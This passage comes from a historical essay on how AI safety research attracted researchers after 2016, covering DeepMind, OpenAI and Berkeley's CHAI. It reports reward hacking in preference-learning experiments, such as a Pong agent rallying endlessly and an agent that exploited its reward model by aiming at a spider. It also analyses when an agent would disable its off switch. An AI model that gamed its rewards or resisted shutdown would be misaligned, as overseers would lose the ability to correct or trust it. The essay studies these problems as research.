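People concerned about long-term AI risk also approved of the paper. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and judged its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. That summer MIRI presented its own agenda for advanced ML systems. In MIRI's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the speaker considered it plausible that future AGI would share many qualities with the ML systems of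 the time. By January 2017, Mallah (2017) was drawing on both of MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a Future of Life Institute survey of safety research.

Workshops gave the subject a place at the main ML conferences, though the first was not a result of the paper. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, had invited submissions in early April for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop held at ICML in New York on 23 June, two days after the paper came out. A second workshop of the same name took place at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) co-sponsored it, and CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* reports that the workshop featured 29 papers on AI safety.

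The advertised topics were familiar. The description of NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* covers how to build systems that cope with new or hostile inputs and how to deploy them where people can't monitor everything, with self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. ICML held the workshop again in 2017. The description of ICLR's 2019 workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, is more direct about the future. It includes problems that more advanced systems might make worse, such as finding cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective.

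Amodei also told Baum that, since he had moved to OpenAI that summer, a number of people had said they wanted to work on these topics. Some were new to machine learning and others had been in it for a while. He had met nobody who opposed the research, but he had heard people say it was someone else's job, which he did not mind as long as enough others took it up. Krueger had met with much the same polite lack of interest, so although the paper was well received, most of its readers did not become safety researchers.

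Researchers have continued to use the paper's list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and describes a simulated test of side effects, in which an agent has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in ways it cannot reverse. This test is close to the vase experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggested.

The best-known successor is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Schulman and Steinhardt, posted in September 2021. Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that this is a wider idea of safety because it includes monitoring systems and the larger context in which people deploy them. The 2016 paper had focused mainly on how a designer trains a single system.

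In the conversation at Anthropic, a speaker who is evidently Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, said that the list had not held up well and that its five problems were not really the right ones. He still thought the paper had been an important moment because it built agreement that there was something real to study.

### The dispute over leaving out extinction

Muehlhauser had heard the main objection to a paper like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" more than two years before it appeared. In January 2014 he told Steinhardt that he had once drafted an introduction to AI risk, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", that left out superintelligence. Some people disliked the draft because they expected it to draw researchers to work that was "barely valuable at all", but he thought it was worth trying.

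He also had a practical reason to worry. He had learned from MIRI's workshops that people who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could work all day on something closely related and still produce nothing useful for safety. The people who contributed most kept asking how an AI would use the result. Readers have no reason to ask that question if a paper never explains the larger danger.

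The objection applies to some of the five problems more than others. A researcher could spend years improving the confidence estimates of speech recognisers without learning much about controlling a system that resists correction. Safe exploration already had a large literature, so some people who worked on it after 2016 would have done so without the paper. Reward hacking and scalable supervision are much closer to the original worry, since they concern systems that pursue the wrong goal or that people cannot fully check.

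Amodei replied that the danger Bostrom described was the same set of problems in a system more powerful than people. He did not rule out the extreme scenarios and was glad that someone was thinking about them, but he expected to learn more by testing a real system, finding which part of a problem it had, and trying again. In 2014, Steinhardt had made the related argument that the best way to make progress on a very hard problem was to turn it into a series of increasingly difficult problems. He admitted that work on the easy problems might be entirely different in character from work on the hard ones.

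That is the weakest point in the reply. It is hard to study an agent that behaves well only because it has recognised a test when the available systems are too simple to recognise one. In 2016 a researcher who chose problems for their immediate value to machine learning had little reason to choose this one, and the paper gives it a single sentence. The reply also assumes that researchers can try again, which MIRI thought an advanced AI might not allow.

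Still, the critics were comparing the paper with one that nobody in machine learning was likely to publish. Olah apparently needed to canvass 20 colleagues even for a version that did not mention extinction. Jared Kaplan, a physicist thanked in the paper who later co-founded Anthropic, recalled that AI researchers at the time seemed scarred by the field's past disappointments and treated ambitious ideas as forbidden. A paper about extinction would probably have had fewer authors and been received less warmly.

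Steinhardt's case also counts against the objection, since he cared about the safety of autonomous systems without accepting all of MIRI's claims about self-improving AI. If the field had required belief in those claims, it might have lost him and others like him. The omission probably brought in more useful researchers than it misdirected, but counting everyone who took up one of the five problems would overstate how many joined because they feared losing control of AI.

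## The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

A researcher who liked the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still needed funding to work on them. From 2016, two of the best-known AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, provided it. Each built a small safety team whose members trained neural networks and wrote conference papers much as their colleagues did. Both laboratories also offered money, computing power and prestige, so it is unclear whether people joined for the safety research or for those benefits.

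### DeepMind's founders and the early community

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The next year, they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, the theorist who devised AIXI.

The early AI risk community helped DeepMind's founders find their first big investor. According to a blogger's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

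Legg disagreed with the institute's strategy, however. In 2009 he thought it was betting on a single, highly constrained design, which he expected to fail. He preferred to back several promising teams, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. DeepMind's early hiring fits this plan. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes a first team with backgrounds in neuroscience, deep learning, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics, and does not mention safety specialists.

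He told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk in job interviews about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how people reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". DeepMind's researchers had therefore often heard the argument in their interviews, when few others in machine learning had heard it at all. But DeepMind was hiring them to build AI, and taking the job showed only that they could tolerate the subject.

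### The first members

DeepMind's safety research became visible in 2016. Laurent Orseau, by then at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a method for interrupting a reinforcement learning agent without teaching it to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. The paper restated the early community's off-switch problem for algorithms that ML researchers already used. The University of Oxford quoted Orseau as calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

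Business Insider later reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that the team was still very small when he applied and that all three founders interviewed him. TIME's profile could give the impression that Legg had led such a team since 2010, but DeepMind probably went about six years with a founder who worried about AI risk and without much of a safety team.

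Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Amodei joined around July 2016. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI had about 55 staff. The safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

| Early safety researcher | Laboratory | Background |
|---|---|---|
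| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Doctorate under Hutter, prize from the Singularity Institute |
| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | AGI research, replied to Kruel's letter |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Doctorate in statistics at Harvard, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Doctorate under Hutter, postdoc at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind | Doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge |
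| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Biophysics, then machine learning at Baidu and Google |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Theory of quantum computing, work with MIRI |

Six of the seven had some contact with the early community or its ideas before they took these jobs, and Ortega seems to be the exception. So at the start the laboratories mostly employed people who were already concerned. Of the three steps towards joining the field, the laboratories mainly helped with two, by giving people a problem to work on and a job. They did less to persuade people that the argument deserved attention.

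Around 2012, Leike was a master's student working on software verification when he became interested in AGI and its safety by reading about them online. He then came across AIXI. Because nobody could tell what AGI would look like, he chose to study it through theory, which would hold for any design. His doctoral work included a joint result with MIRI about idealised agents that learn to predict one another. He went to the Future of Humanity Institute to continue doing theory.

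Leike changed his mind within months. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that DeepMind's Atari-playing program and its Go program, AlphaGo, had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. There was very little theory about such systems, and what existed suggested that they shouldn't really work, but he could experiment on them straight away. He also thought he had got lost in technical details that mattered for publishing papers on AIXI but taught him little about real systems.

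### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 the two teams published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), with Amodei and Legg among the co-authors. They wanted to train agents for tasks in which nobody can write down a suitable reward function. They started from the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither perform nor define. For example, most people can recognise a graceful backflip, though hardly anyone could write an equation for one.

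The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much reward as possible. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which estimates what people want.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
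3. The reward model learns from all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for two clips, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

*P*(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Suppose the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. That error is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. Training reduces the total error over all the pairs, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

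People also sometimes click on the wrong clip, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any choice was random, which would lower the 73% in the example to 71%. They trained several reward models at once and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In later tests, this way of choosing pairs made the results worse on some tasks.

Most of the people giving feedback were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

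The method worked best on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure run. After 700 comparisons, agents without access to the true reward did nearly as well as agents trained on it. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a similar standard algorithm, because people rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking another car. In Q\*bert, the agent failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

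In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in less than an hour.

One failure was at least as relevant to safety. When Christiano and colleagues collected feedback only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that this happens because an agent, as it learns, gets into situations the reward model wasn't trained on, and the model still makes confident predictions. In a later experiment with another Atari game, an agent learned to stand next to a spider, start to shoot and turn away. The reward model predicted a hit and gave a reward every time, even though the spider survived.

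These are cases of reward hacking and distributional shift, two of the five problems in the 2016 paper. In Pong, researchers could watch the failure happen, and they found that regular feedback throughout training prevented it. Such experiments gave researchers the kind of feedback on their ideas that Aaronson had found lacking in the early community's work. But success in Pong is weak evidence about systems that can deceive the people judging them.

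### Why the work suited people with no view on extinction

A reader could use everything in the 2017 paper without thinking about human extinction. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom and Russell in a single sentence on recent concerns about misaligned objectives, and they close by hoping that powerful systems will serve complex human values. The rest of the paper addresses a practical obstacle. Reinforcement learning had succeeded at tasks that a program could score, such as Go, but most useful tasks can't be scored that way.

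Other researchers were already working on this obstacle for their own reasons. Christiano and colleagues cite a long series of earlier papers on learning from ratings and rankings, and say their main contribution was to scale the approach to deep learning. Michael Littman co-wrote one of the papers they cite, from the same year. He had rejected the early community's conclusion about extinction in his reply to Kruel, but he still helped with a problem that its members now considered important.

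Leike told Wiblin and Harris that AI and AI safety were "not like two different things", and that anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for safety. He said in 2019 that robotics researchers were beginning to need reward models because the real world does not come with a reward function. He also hoped for more safety benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers compare their methods, because someone who does well on an accepted benchmark can publish the result or get a job. Steinhardt had given MIRI much the same advice in 2014.

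Amodei told Wiblin that in 2017 most of OpenAI's staff thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the preferences paper partly to change their minds. Some colleagues then said they saw how it could be done. Others called the work ordinary machine learning and did not see what it had to do with AGI. Amodei accepted that they might be right. In that case, he would have done some useful machine learning, and safety research would have to wait.

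That second reaction suggests one reason recruits are hard to count. Training on human preferences later became a standard part of making chatbots, including ChatGPT, and many engineers now work on it to improve a product. They use a method that came partly from safety research, but few people would say the field of AI safety recruited them.

### The teams after 2017

By late 2019 DeepMind's technical safety team had three parts. One studied the incentives agents have in different situations, another studied how existing agents make decisions, and the third, led by Leike, worked on reward models. Leike's group was trying to extend the 2017 method to tasks that people cannot judge on their own, by breaking the judgement into parts and training other agents to help with each part. Hutter, who had supervised both Legg and Leike, also joined DeepMind in 2019.

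In 2024 Google DeepMind described its AGI Safety & Alignment team as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, a subject that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had avoided eight years earlier. One branch of the team works on alignment, including ways to supervise systems and to understand what happens inside them, and another works on the safety of the most advanced models.

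OpenAI's original team broke up sooner. Amodei, Olah, Tom Brown (another co-author of the preferences paper) and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Christiano left the same year to start a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he became head of alignment, according to Wiblin.

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the work a higher profile by creating a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Filan (2023) explains in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Sutskever, who had helped win the 2012 ImageNet contest, was already OpenAI's chief scientist and had little to gain in pay or status from leading the team.

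The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, which by 2026 was one of the leading developers of AI models.

### Research style or resources

The resources explain why people who cared about safety chose these laboratories over a university or MIRI, but they are a much weaker explanation of why an ML researcher would choose safety over other topics. Everyone at OpenAI in 2017 had the same colleagues, computers and reputation, yet only about one in twenty worked mainly on safety. Leike pointed out in 2018 that people with doctorates in machine learning had no trouble finding very well-paid jobs. A safety post at DeepMind therefore offered them no obvious financial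 advantage.

The laboratories removed a career penalty. Before 2016, an ML researcher who wanted to work on AI risk usually had to leave the field or do the work in their spare time, and give up the usual ways of building a career. At DeepMind, the same person could publish at NeurIPS and later move to another ML job. Amodei told Wiblin that one advantage of training in machine learning was that people who decided against safety would still have excellent options. This supports the incentives explanation, but only in a limited form, because removing the penalty helps those who already want to do the work.

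The early research didn't need much computing power. Training one agent on an Atari game took about a day on a single graphics processor, which Christiano and colleagues estimated cost about $25. The 5,000 or so comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The whole paper needed many such runs, but a university group could have paid for them. Later work on large language models cost far more. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google mainly because Google promised enough computing power, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

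Members' accounts emphasise the research and the people around them. Amodei told Wiblin he had joined OpenAI because it had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research. He came from Google, which had plenty of money and computers. Leike said he benefited from seeing new projects as they unfolded and from sitting across from two famous professors. He also valued DeepMind's research engineers, who built and tuned the models and left him more time to think. People rarely say in a recorded interview that they took a job for the salary, so these accounts probably understate its importance. The colleagues and engineers they praised also helped make experimental research possible, so the style of research cannot be fully separated from the resources behind it.

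Leike said in 2018 that DeepMind would have liked to hire more people for safety but could not find enough who had the right training and were also excited about the subject. He thought the shortage of people was much larger than the shortage of money. If pay and prestige had been the main obstacle, these jobs should have filled quickly. Amodei's remarks to Wiblin suggest that the shortage was in machine learning expertise. He met many people who were passionate about safety but lacked a very strong background in machine learning, and OpenAI would not lower its standards for them.

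The early community had evidently made people care about AI risk, but many of them had not trained in machine learning, where the jobs now were. The community could lose recruits this way without putting anyone off. Someone whom LessWrong had persuaded in 2010 and encouraged to start a doctorate in machine learning could have been ready when DeepMind or OpenAI began hiring. Leike was one of the few who arrived in time, and he had studied theory.

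In 2019 he also advised the safety community to learn the language of machine learning and write papers for NeurIPS, because vague blog posts were hard to criticise or build on. His own interest had begun with things he read online, so he knew informal writing could reach a student, but he did not think it could engage researchers in an established field.

### The objection about more capable systems

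Some people worried about AI risk thought they should not work at the laboratories. A safety researcher who joins DeepMind or OpenAI adds to its talent and makes it look more responsible, which may help it attract other staff. Methods that make a system follow instructions also make it more useful, so they bring in customers and investment and speed up the development of stronger systems. If the danger comes from building such systems before anyone knows how to control them, the researcher may do more harm than good.

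Amodei answered that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might, if anything, speed it up, though probably only a little. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that such concerns were "overemphasized". He advised people early in their careers to build skills in machine learning before turning to safety, even if their work in the meantime advanced AI in general. His later, stronger argument for working inside a laboratory was that safety researchers had to understand the technology in detail and be present when the decisions were made. He did not think anyone could add safety to an AGI at the end, or get it right by handing theoretical advice to the people building it.

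Amodei's estimate was reasonable for 2017, when OpenAI's safety team had two members and its best-known product was a simulated robot that did backflips. It looks less secure after ChatGPT. Training on human preferences helped turn language models into a product that a great many people wanted to use, and that success intensified competition between companies. But several groups had been working on learning from human feedback before 2017, and companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue it. Safety researchers probably brought the method forward by an unknown number of months or years.

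Leike's argument about being present depends on whether a laboratory listens to its safety staff. His departure from OpenAI counts against that argument, since he had led the alignment work and still could not get the computing power he thought it needed. The founders of Anthropic also gave up on influencing OpenAI from within. They then built advanced models themselves, believing that a developer focused on safety can do research on the strongest systems and set an example for others. People who accept the objection would see Anthropic as the clearest case of what it predicts, because a safety team grew into another competitor.

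The early community faces the same charge, since Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel helped launch DeepMind. The effects on recruitment were mixed. ChatGPT may have shortened the time available for safety research, but it also finally convinced Bengio to take part in it.

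## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

DeepMind and OpenAI struggled to find people who cared about safety and had trained in machine learning. A university group could train such people, and Stuart Russell founded one, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Its best-known early papers are as mathematical as much of MIRI's work, yet they appeared at major AI conferences, so they help to show whether formality kept ML researchers away from MIRI.

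### Russell's route to the problem

The first edition of Russell's textbook, in 1994, had a section titled "What if we do succeed?" He explained in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he wrote it because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about the question much. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of the field was not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

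He gave his reasons for this neglect in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), in which Steinhardt also took part. For years, Russell said, the danger had been a subject for science fiction and for a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Experts sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on their field, and thinking about it took time away from their own projects. But he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to create one, and expected them to need a few years to publish it and get some results. He thought government funders such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, were likely to pay for a full programme only after that.

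Russell's remark about credentials supports the style explanation, and he made it while most of the field was still ignoring the subject. But the framework would still have been missing even if the prose had been better.

His own framework took shape that year. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Wolchover, 2020) reports that it struck him on the Paris metro, on his way to choir rehearsal, that the purpose of AI should be to improve the overall quality of human experience. He did not know how a machine could tell what that was. A few months later, he talked with Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry and saw that inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had been developing since 1998, might help. In this method, a system watches a person's behaviour and works out what reward that person is pursuing. A household robot that sees its owner grind beans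 every morning should infer that she values coffee.

Russell also drafted the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for the grants Musk was funding, according to Quanta Magazine. Some may have relabelled existing work, but money could apparently attract many more researchers than argument had.

### The founding of the center

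Open Philanthropy (2016) gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, and gave MIRI $500,000 in the same year. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell. It hoped a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in it, and would establish the work as part of machine learning.

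Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. So even a famous professor with his own research programme depended on a funder that cared about AI risk.

The other founding members were established academics:

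- Pieter Abbeel, who worked on robotics and deep reinforcement learning at Berkeley
- Anca Dragan, who studied how people and robots interact, also at Berkeley
- Tom Griffiths, a Berkeley psychologist who built mathematical models of human thought
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern of Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of the University of Michigan

The center planned to study how machines could learn human values from sources such as text and video, and how they should allow for people's inconsistency. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by BBVA OpenMind, Russell called for the whole field to change direction. He argued that designers should make a machine uncertain about what people want instead of giving it an objective. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of the grant,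 for $11,955,246 over five years.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, wrote the first version of this idea with his three supervisors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and they presented it at NIPS in 2016. Their paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from two flaws in the older method. First, a robot that copies its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, watching an expert work efficiently is often a poor way to learn, whereas a good teacher slows down, explains, and shows the learner what to do when something goes wrong.

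They therefore describe a game between a human and a robot. At each step both of them see the state of the world, *s*, and choose actions, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ. Both then score the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for what the human cares about. She knows it, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for its possible values, which it updates as it watches her. Because they share a reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even without instructions to do so.

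The paper's example has two rounds. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. In the first round, the human makes two items in any combination. In the second, the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose that *θ* is 0.51, so she values paperclips very slightly more. If she simply maximises her own output, she makes two paperclips. The robot learns only that *θ* is above 0.5, puts it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips. She would do better to make one of each, which tells the robot that she values the two about equally:

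| The human makes | Reward in round 1 | The robot makes | Reward in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.10 in the second. The same strategy is best for her whenever *θ* lies between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a robot watched a demonstration on a grid of better and worse squares and then had to navigate on its own. They used 500 random reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations that an algorithm had chosen for teaching than after those of an efficient expert, which went straight to the best square and stayed there. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment does not show how well people would teach.

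The theory also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper describes as infeasible in practice. The center's students could work on such gaps. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game without having to assume that the human is perfectly rational. This was the kind of well-defined next problem that Steinhardt had advised MIRI to offer.

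### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then took up the problem that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had argued about in October 2013. Yudkowsky's block-stacking agent guards its off switch because it is sure of its goal and being switched off can only lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if the agent is trying to serve a person and is unsure what she wants.

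Wolchover gives an example with a robot called Robbie and a woman called Harriet. Robbie can book her an expensive hotel room, which could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. If all these values are equally likely, the average is +10. Robbie has three options:

1. Book the room without asking, which is worth 10 on average.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the booking and wait, so that Harriet can either allow it or switch Robbie off.

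There is a 60% chance that the room is good for her, in which case she allows the booking and it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she switches Robbie off and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. The extra 8 comes from preventing a bad booking, which has a 40% chance of happening and would be worth −20 on average. Robbie leaves the switch alone because her decision to press it is evidence that the booking would have been a mistake.

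The result depends on how uncertain Robbie is and how reliable Harriet is. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice at some fixed rate, however much is at stake. (The paper's own model makes errors more common when little is at stake.) In each row below, booking at once is worth 10:

| Robbie's belief about the room's value | Waiting, if Harriet never errs | Waiting, if she errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which Robbie stops waiting |
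|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 18.0 | 12.8 | 31% |
| −5 to +25 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 4% |
| Exactly +10 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its user's preferences will bypass its off switch if it sees any chance that she will press it by mistake. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But if the robot is certain and wrong, its designers again face the original problem of a machine that resists being switched off.

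The result can also fail if Robbie has another way to learn what Harriet wants, because it could disable the switch, find out that way, and then decide for itself. Making a robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because the robot would be of little use, so designers need its uncertainty to match the evidence. The game also assumes the hardest part, which is that the robot aims at what is good for Harriet.

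Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for any belief and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human with limited powers of reasoning and again found that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

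### Formality, venue and subject matter

"The Off-Switch Game" consists of definitions, theorems and graphs, with no experiment on a trained system. IJCAI accepted it in 2017, which showed that formal work on a robot that resists shutdown could get into a leading AI conference. But IJCAI covers all of AI, and deep learning researchers paid more attention to NIPS and ICML.

MIRI had published on the same problem two years earlier, when Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky presented "Corrigibility" at a 2015 AAAI workshop. They looked for a way to alter an agent's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as an agent that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The two papers are similar in topic and formality, so neither factor easily explains why they appeared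 at different venues.

The two papers still differ in important ways. The Berkeley paper treats the human's choice as information and connects the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. It also reports a positive result, whereas MIRI had mostly found obstacles. Russell and Abbeel, who co-wrote it, were well known in the field. Attitudes to safety had also improved between 2015 and 2017, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

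Most of MIRI's other work differed much more from CHAI's in subject matter. Inverse reinforcement learning had been appearing at ML conferences since 2000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game reduces to a type of planning problem for which researchers already had algorithms, and they mention uses in self-driving cars and personal assistants. Russell told Quanta Magazine that companies would have a strong incentive to get values right, because nobody would buy a domestic robot after one had cooked the family cat. The Löbian obstacle had no such literature, algorithms or commercial demand, so sending a paper about it to NIPS would have given ML researchers no more reason to care.

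The Berkeley papers are good evidence that formality was not the main barrier. They are weaker evidence about venue, because a conference paper needs a topic its reviewers recognise. The connection to existing research seems to have mattered most, since it made publication and supervision possible. A doctoral student could extend the game with familiar tools, publish the result and earn a degree, whereas MIRI could offer a salary but not a doctorate.

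People close to the early community could work in this form too. The 2017 general analysis grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings on MIRI's research topics. Neither Berkeley paper needed deep learning, so the weakness of earlier AI systems doesn't explain why nobody wrote them sooner. But progress in AI did affect Russell's motivation. He told GiveWell in 2014 that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five or ten years before.

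By 2020 Bengio had read Russell's book and told Wolchover that Russell's ideas were "making their way into the minds of the AI community". He thought deep learning could put them into practice with more research.

### Where the students went

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students:

| Later post | Former students |
|---|---|
| AI safety organisation or team | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS, a training programme), Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests AI models), Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI) |
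| University | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernandez Fisac (Princeton) |
| Other company post | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Seven of the 15 listed graduates went to organisations or teams devoted to safety. That count understates how many still work on safety, since Hadfield-Menell built his academic career on it. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) names a graduate missing from the list, Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. It also reports that the center's students published 32 papers in a year, some at NeurIPS and ICML.

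It is harder to tell how many of the 15 the center recruited. Filan was already concerned, having worked with Marcus Hutter in 2016 on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 from a master's degree at MIT, and his research turned towards safety while he was there. Shah began a doctorate in 2014 on getting computers to write programs, and moved to the center in his fourth year, after something else had convinced him that safe AI was important. The profiles of the other 12 do not include their views on AI risk before they arrived, so anywhere from two to 14 of the 15 could already have been concerned when they joined. At least five of the 15 began their doctorates before the center existed.

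The center's affiliates include people who took different sides in the earlier arguments, such as Krueger and Michael Littman, who had told Kruel that the chance of extinction through AI was vanishingly small. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, joined the center's staff.

Steinhardt is also an affiliate and runs his own research group at Berkeley. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, worked at OpenAI, and by 2025 also led Transluce, a research organisation, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications, including a 2025 ICML paper with Dragan and Erik Jones on how attackers can combine individually safe AI models. This record shows that safety research could sustain an ordinary academic career, but not what Steinhardt's students believed when they arrived or where they went afterwards.

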